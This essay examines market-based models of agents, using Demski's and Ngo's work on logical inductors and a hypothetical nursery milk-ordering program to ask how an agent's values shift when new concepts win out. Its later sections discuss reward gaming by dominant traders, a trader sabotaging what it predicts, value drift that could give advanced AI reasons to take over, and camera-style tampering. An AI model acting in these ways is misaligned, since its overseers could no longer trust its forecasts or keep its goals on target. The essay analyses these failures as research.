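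Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, lets a question's creator choose whether the probabilities of its answers must add up to 100 per cent. If they must, a new answer is split off from the answer "Other". According to a 2024 version of the site's code, *create-answer-cpmm.ts*, anyone who owns Yes shares in Other gets the same number of Yes shares in the new answer for free. The program also converts No shares in Other into Yes shares in all the earlier answers. Like the Iowa rule, these rules preserve what people's bets will pay.

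A new answer's first price on Manifold is much rougher than 5 cents out of 20. Suppose "Other" is priced at 20 per cent because its pool contains 400 Yes shares and 100 No shares, and adding an answer costs 100 units of play money. The code initially prices both the new answer and the remaining "Other" at 20 per cent. The prices of all the answers then total 120 per cent, so the program bets against every answer until the total falls to 100. The new answer's price reflects its likelihood only after people start to trade it.

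The much larger exchange Polymarket seems to follow the second rule. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* describes events that start with some named outcomes, an Other, and several placeholders such as "Person A". When a new candidate appears, the exchange gives a placeholder that person's name, and Other no longer covers them. The guide doesn't mention any new shares for the owners of Other, and it advises against trading Other directly. A placeholder is an odd kind of good because it is listed before anyone knows what it will mean.

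All these rules assume that the person adding an outcome knows how it relates to the old ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Multiple Alt-ernatives* describes a Manifold market on the reasons for OpenAI's leadership crisis, where users could add their own answers. Some added answers that were already listed or barely differed from one that was, as with "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". The result was a "free-for-all that told us nothing". Dividing Other correctly would not have helped, because the new answers also overlapped with the named ones.

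### Where the new goods come from

Demski's model doesn't explain who thinks of a new good. It assumes that one is on the list each day, much as traders enter a logical inductor from an existing list. Letting newcomers bring shares gives them a possible reward. If Nora arrives with shares in "the strips are contaminated" and other traders come to want them, she makes money. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the concept is useful. Traders can use the price of Nora's good to predict the next test without buying any, and a fashionable concept with no predictive value could make its inventor rich.

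The first price is just as arbitrary as it is on Manifold. Suppose traders treat the new good as Alice and Bob treated G. If Nora commits 1 cent to buying it and nobody sells it short, the only price that leaves the market-maker without risk is $1, as though contamination were certain. If someone else also commits half a cent to selling it short, the price is 67 cents. More traders would presumably join once they noticed such a price, but nothing in the model makes them consider the ten tests the inspector has already run.

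The model also doesn't tie the new good to the older ones. Contracts can't do this, because they only combine goods already on the list. In *Informality*, Demski admits that they merely "remix" the meaning of those goods, whereas a new concept may require possibilities that weren't there before. His tentative solution is to make each good a string of letters and look for patterns in how people trade one string for another. If traders will always swap a sentence containing "H₂O" for the same sentence with "water", and vice versa, the two terms are synonyms in that market. If traders will swap one sentence for another but not the reverse, the first makes a stronger claim. For example, "I could find my way back to the house" is stronger than "I could find my way back to the yard", because someone might reach the yard without being able to find the house.

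The connections would then come from the traders' behaviour, so nobody would have to specify them when listing a good. Demski suggests that people understand a string properly only if they can translate it into a context where such substitutions are reliable, as they are in algebra. They are less reliable in ordinary speech. For example, a doll's-house chair is a chair, but you can't replace "chair" with "doll's-house chair" in "I need a chair to sit on".

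A commenter on *Informality* points out that substitution can also merge distinct concepts. An object's inertial mass (how strongly it resists a push) always equals its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it), so a market would probably trade claims about one for claims about the other at equal prices. They are still different concepts, and physicists test whether the two masses are equal. A market that merged them into one good would have no price for the possibility that they differ.

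## What happens to an agent's goals when concepts compete in a market

De Blanc's agent stops planning because its utility function doesn't cover the new states. An agent whose beliefs are market prices needn't stop, because listing a new good leaves the old ones in place, and any old good its goal refers to still has a price. But if hardly anyone trades that good, its price may not mean much, and a goal that depends on it may not last.

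Suppose a program orders milk for a nursery. Its goal is to buy "fresh" milk, meaning milk that left the cow within the last two days. The program also predicts whether each day's milk will sour by evening, and at first freshness is its best predictor. Then someone lists a new good, "the milk contains few bacteria", which predicts souring much better, and trade in "fresh" stops. The program now has to choose between two kinds of milk, and its old goal favours day-old farm milk that is full of bacteria over week-old carton milk that has been heat-treated and contains almost none.

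There are three accounts of where an agent's values are located in such a market, and they lead to different predictions about what the program will buy. The predictions below come from applying each account to this example and are not published results.

### Betting on beliefs, bidding for actions and voting on values

Ngo has proposed a toy model of a rational agent, which he calls messy and hacky but better than nothing. The agent contains traders who take part in three institutions:

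- A prediction market pays traders for correctly predicting what the agent will observe.
- An auction sells control of the agent's actions for the next N time steps. Traders earn money if their actions bring reward or increase the value the agent expects in future.
- In an election, traders pay to vote on which actions earn reward and which states have value.

Traders also pay for the computing time they use, so two traders that do similar calculations can save money by merging.

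The auction follows the boundedly rational inductive agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). A trader that expects a plan to earn £10 has no reason to bid more than £10 for the right to carry it out, and a trader that regularly overestimates its plans will lose money. However, the theory covers only one decision at a time. If a plan takes three days, one trader could do the groundwork and another could outbid it on the last day and collect the reward. Selling control for N steps prevents this only if the plan takes no more than N steps.

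Ngo argues that the agent's values will come to be stated in whichever concepts earn money:

1. Traders earn money by predicting well or acting well.
2. Votes cost money, so the traders who earn the most will dominate the election.
3. These traders already use certain concepts to predict and act, and voting in the same concepts is simpler than maintaining a second set.
4. The agent's values will therefore be stated in those concepts.

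The first step has exceptions, some of which Ngo introduces. He suggests representing people's hardwired concern for social status as a heavily subsidized trader that focuses on status. That trader could keep voting even if its concepts predicted nothing.

The second step assumes that rich traders spend their money on votes. Suppose two traders make identical forecasts, but one spends 5 per cent of its money on votes every day. After 30 days, it will have about a fifth as much money as the other. The market therefore favours traders who vote only when they can earn the money back, for instance by voting to reward something they are good at. Good forecasters who can't earn money back by voting might have little influence on the agent's values.

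The third step is plausible, but it concerns only the vocabulary of the votes. A trader who thinks in terms of bacteria will find it simplest to vote about bacteria, but it could vote for few or many, and someone making yoghurt would want many. Dropping the concept of fresh milk may also save little effort, because a trader needs only the date of milking to vote for fresh milk. The argument is stronger for concepts that are hard to maintain and don't help with prediction.

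To apply the model to the nursery, suppose a trader called Fern makes predictions using the concept of freshness and has £99. Bea, who uses the concept of bacteria, joins with £1. They bet like Mary and Tom in the Kelly market. Each day Bea gives the actual result a probability of 0.9 and Fern gives it 0.6, so the ratio of Bea's money to Fern's grows by half. Fern votes for fresh milk and Bea for milk with few bacteria. For simplicity, their votes are proportional to their wealth and cost them nothing.

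| Days since Bea joined | Fern's share of the votes | Majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | farm milk |
| 10 | 63% | farm milk |
| 12 | 43% | carton milk |
| 20 | 3% | carton milk |

Under majority voting, the program loses its old value on day 12. Ngo also points to a rule that Newberry and Ord proposed for combining moral views, which selects each voter's favourite option with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes. This rule would only dilute the old value, so on day 20 the program would still have about a 3 per cent chance of buying farm milk.

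Fern could preserve more of her value by merging with Bea. On day 5 she still has 93 per cent of the money, so she could insist that the merged trader keep voting for fresh milk, but by day 20 she has little to bargain with. Ngo says he would like to understand merging better but expects it to be intractable in general, because it depends on how the particular traders work internally.

### Collectors and investors

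Demski distinguishes investors, who buy what they expect to rise in price, from collectors, who buy what they consider valuable in itself. Most traders fall between the two. The judge with unlimited money is a pure collector, since it buys whatever it knows to be true and never tries to sell at a profit. A company that cares only about profit is a pure investor. Demski points out that investors depend on collectors, because the value investors pursue has to come from somebody who wants the thing for its own sake.

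He presents this mainly as an account of evidence, but it extends to goals. Suppose Fern is a collector who thinks a share of "fresh" is worth 80 cents, and buys whenever the price is lower. If all the investors leave, the price can stay at 80 cents without Fern spending anything, because nobody is selling. In Ngo's model, Fern loses her influence when a better concept takes over the betting, but here she loses nothing when the investors leave, and the old value carries over unchanged.

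The price becomes expensive to defend only if other traders bet against it. Short sellers must set aside 20 cents for each share they sell at 80 cents, while Fern must pay 80 cents to buy it. Every 10 cents they commit therefore costs her 40 cents. If she has only 40 cents, she can't support the price against any further short selling. A trader with unlimited money could, but according to *Market Logic II*, rational traders come to dominate the market over time, which suggests that a collector with limited money could eventually be too poor to support the price.

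Fern also has to be able to recognise fresh milk. If the farm stops printing the milking date because customers now ask only about bacteria, she can no longer tell which milk to value. And Demski's market sets prices but doesn't choose actions, so "fresh" could stay at 80 cents while the program bought cartons. To preserve the goal in practice, the designer would have to make the program's orders depend on that price.

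### The order of the traders as a preference

A researcher whom Ngo mentored proposed the third account in 2026. It treats the order in which a logical inductor considers its traders as a source of preferences, so the agent doesn't need an explicit utility function.

The proposal reinterprets an example from Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. An agent can take either 5 or 10, its utility is the number it takes, and it uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each choice. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking 5 will yield 5, while taking 10 would yield less, say 0. The agent therefore takes 5. The bets on 5 prove correct, and the market cancels the bets on 10 because they were conditional on the agent taking 10. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets in the next round, so the agent may never take the 10.

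Garrabrant treats this as an obstacle to building a good decision-maker. In the 2026 proposal, this instead means that the agent strongly prefers 5, and that a utility function that ranks 10 higher doesn't fit its behaviour. Someone who wanted an agent that preferred 10 could change the order of the traders.

In the nursery, suppose Fern comes first on the list and starts with £90 of the market's £100. She bets only that the children will drink the milk if the program buys it from the farm and refuse it if the program buys cartons. The program always buys farm milk, so nobody tests her prediction about cartons. Bea can win at most the £10 held by the traders who bet on whether milk will sour, which is never enough to outweigh Fern if the total stays at £100. The old value therefore carries over as long as the program avoids cartons.

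If the farm closed for a week and the children happily drank carton milk, Fern would lose her bets and the preference could disappear. Garrabrant also considers making the agent explore by taking every action with some small probability. In his example, the agent then learns to take 10 almost all the time. But a single bad action could be disastrous, and an action taken at random may have different effects from the same action taken as a policy. The program wouldn't discover a discount for regular customers, for example, by buying one carton every few months.

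The proposal stretches the word "preference", because someone who prefers fresh milk would usually still prefer it after learning that children drink both kinds. Fern's influence on the program looks more like an uncorrected mistaken belief. The researcher replies that if preferences are just a concept for predicting what an agent will do, the preferences its actions reveal are the only ones it has. That may be enough to predict the next order, but the nursery's manager would want to know whether the program values freshness or is wrong about cartons, since only a mistake should disappear when someone tests it.

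### A rich trader could choose easy rewards

In Ngo's model, a rich trader could vote to reward something it finds easy, collect the reward, and use the money to keep winning votes. Ngo replies that competition would limit its profit. Suppose Bea sets a reward of £10 for ordering carton milk. Any trader could do this, so traders would bid nearly £10 for control of the shopping, and the winner would make almost no profit. To keep making money, Bea would need a reward that only she could earn, which is harder to arrange.

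A commenter answers that a trader who already has most of the money could stay in power by doing an easy task perfectly, even if others could do it equally well. The commenter thinks only exploration, or an equivalent such as giving money to random traders, would prevent this. Ngo accepts that he can't rule this out, but hopes to make it unlikely by adjusting the details of the model. He compares it to people who join a cult and then look for evidence that the cult is right.

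One such detail is the price of votes. Ngo suggests that spending more on votes should have diminishing returns, perhaps through quadratic voting, in which n votes cost n² pounds. Bea could then buy only 10 votes with £100, but if she split into 100 traders with £1 each, they could buy 100 votes in total. Each trader would have to pay for its own computation, which would discourage splitting but might not prevent it.

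Another commenter points out that traders can profit from controlling what they predict. If Bea won the auction for the day, she could bet that the milk would sour and then leave it in the sun. Other traders would presumably learn not to bet on whether the milk would sour when Bea was in charge, but the market would stop producing useful forecasts about milk on those days.

### Gradual change can still lead far from the original goal

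A market can change an agent's values gradually, which avoids the sudden failure that de Blanc described, but small changes can add up. If each change of concept reclassified a random 5 per cent of cases, then after 20 changes the agent would agree with its original standard in only about 56 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The changes may also all go in one direction. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent can begin to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The nursery's program might start to treat fresh milk as one example of food with few bacteria, and then food as one example of surroundings with few bacteria. It could then try to stop the children from playing in mud. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for advanced AI systems to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give them reasons to take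 over.

Ngo defends such changes by arguing that they can make values better defined. For example, before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. Darwin's theory changed this idea and showed that it had never been precise. The nursery might similarly decide that "fresh" had always been a rough way of saying "unlikely to make anyone ill". But this defence requires some way to tell whether a change has clarified a value or replaced it, and we can't tell that from a trader's profits.

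A critic of Ngo's account argues that the broader value needn't take over. Someone who loves two particular people might work for everybody's welfare only as a means of helping those two. Likewise, the program could monitor bacteria only to get fresh milk. Ngo agrees that this is possible, which leaves the question of why the means would ever become the goal. One explanation in his market model is that traders who treat the means as the goal can stop paying to maintain the old concept.

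Constantin's rule in *What's a good ontology?*, that an agent should judge each change by its present values, wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from drifting, because earlier changes may have shaped those values. Once Bea has most of the votes, her values determine whether the program accepts the next change, which Fern might have rejected. Giving Fern a permanent veto would prevent this drift, but it would also make it hard for the program to learn that some of her standards were mistaken.

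### The models don't say which outcome is correct

The market models avoid one part of the ontological crisis, since the program can keep ordering milk while its concepts change. But someone still has to decide how "fresh" should apply to cartons. De Blanc chose a translation by how well it preserved predictions. In the market, the choice depends on how much money each trader has and the rules for spending it.

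If the aim is to understand how agents behave, a model of how values change can reasonably leave out how they ought to change, just as ordinary decision theory leaves out which goals are correct. But the nursery's manager wants a program that buys the right milk, and the three accounts imply different purchases even when the program's traders have the same concepts. Ngo notes that observations can settle predictions but not values, which is why his model uses votes instead of bets.

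A subsidised trader could represent what the manager wants, but the manager would have to specify that goal in some set of concepts. If the subsidy went to a trader who recognised fresh milk by its date, the program would keep buying from the farm. If the subsidy went to a trader who responded to the children's health, the program would probably switch to cartons.

Ngo's *Agents as webs of beliefs* offers another possible standard. It treats goals as beliefs that certain basic drives push upwards. Suppose a runner thinks she has a 36 per cent chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4 per cent chance if she doesn't. She gives herself a 25 per cent chance of training, so she puts her overall chance of winning at 12 per cent. Her wish to win can't easily change the 36 or the 4, because those estimates depend on evidence. But it can raise her expectation that she will train, and in this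 model expecting to train leads her to do it. Once she is sure she will train, she puts her chance of winning at 36 per cent.

In Ngo's view, people's drives probably act on simple beliefs such as "I will feel pleasure tomorrow", and influence more complicated goals only through those beliefs. If someone wanted fresh milk only to feel well, learning about bacteria would give them a reason to want carton milk instead. The drive to feel well would stay the same, and would determine which parts of the old goal to keep.

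This works only if the terms that define the drive still apply after the change. A drug that hides the symptoms of food poisoning might satisfy a drive towards feeling well, much as an agent that values pictures of diamonds might tamper with its camera. Ngo also hasn't settled what makes a claim stated in higher-level concepts true or false, since a trader who represents such a concept can only be more or less profitable.
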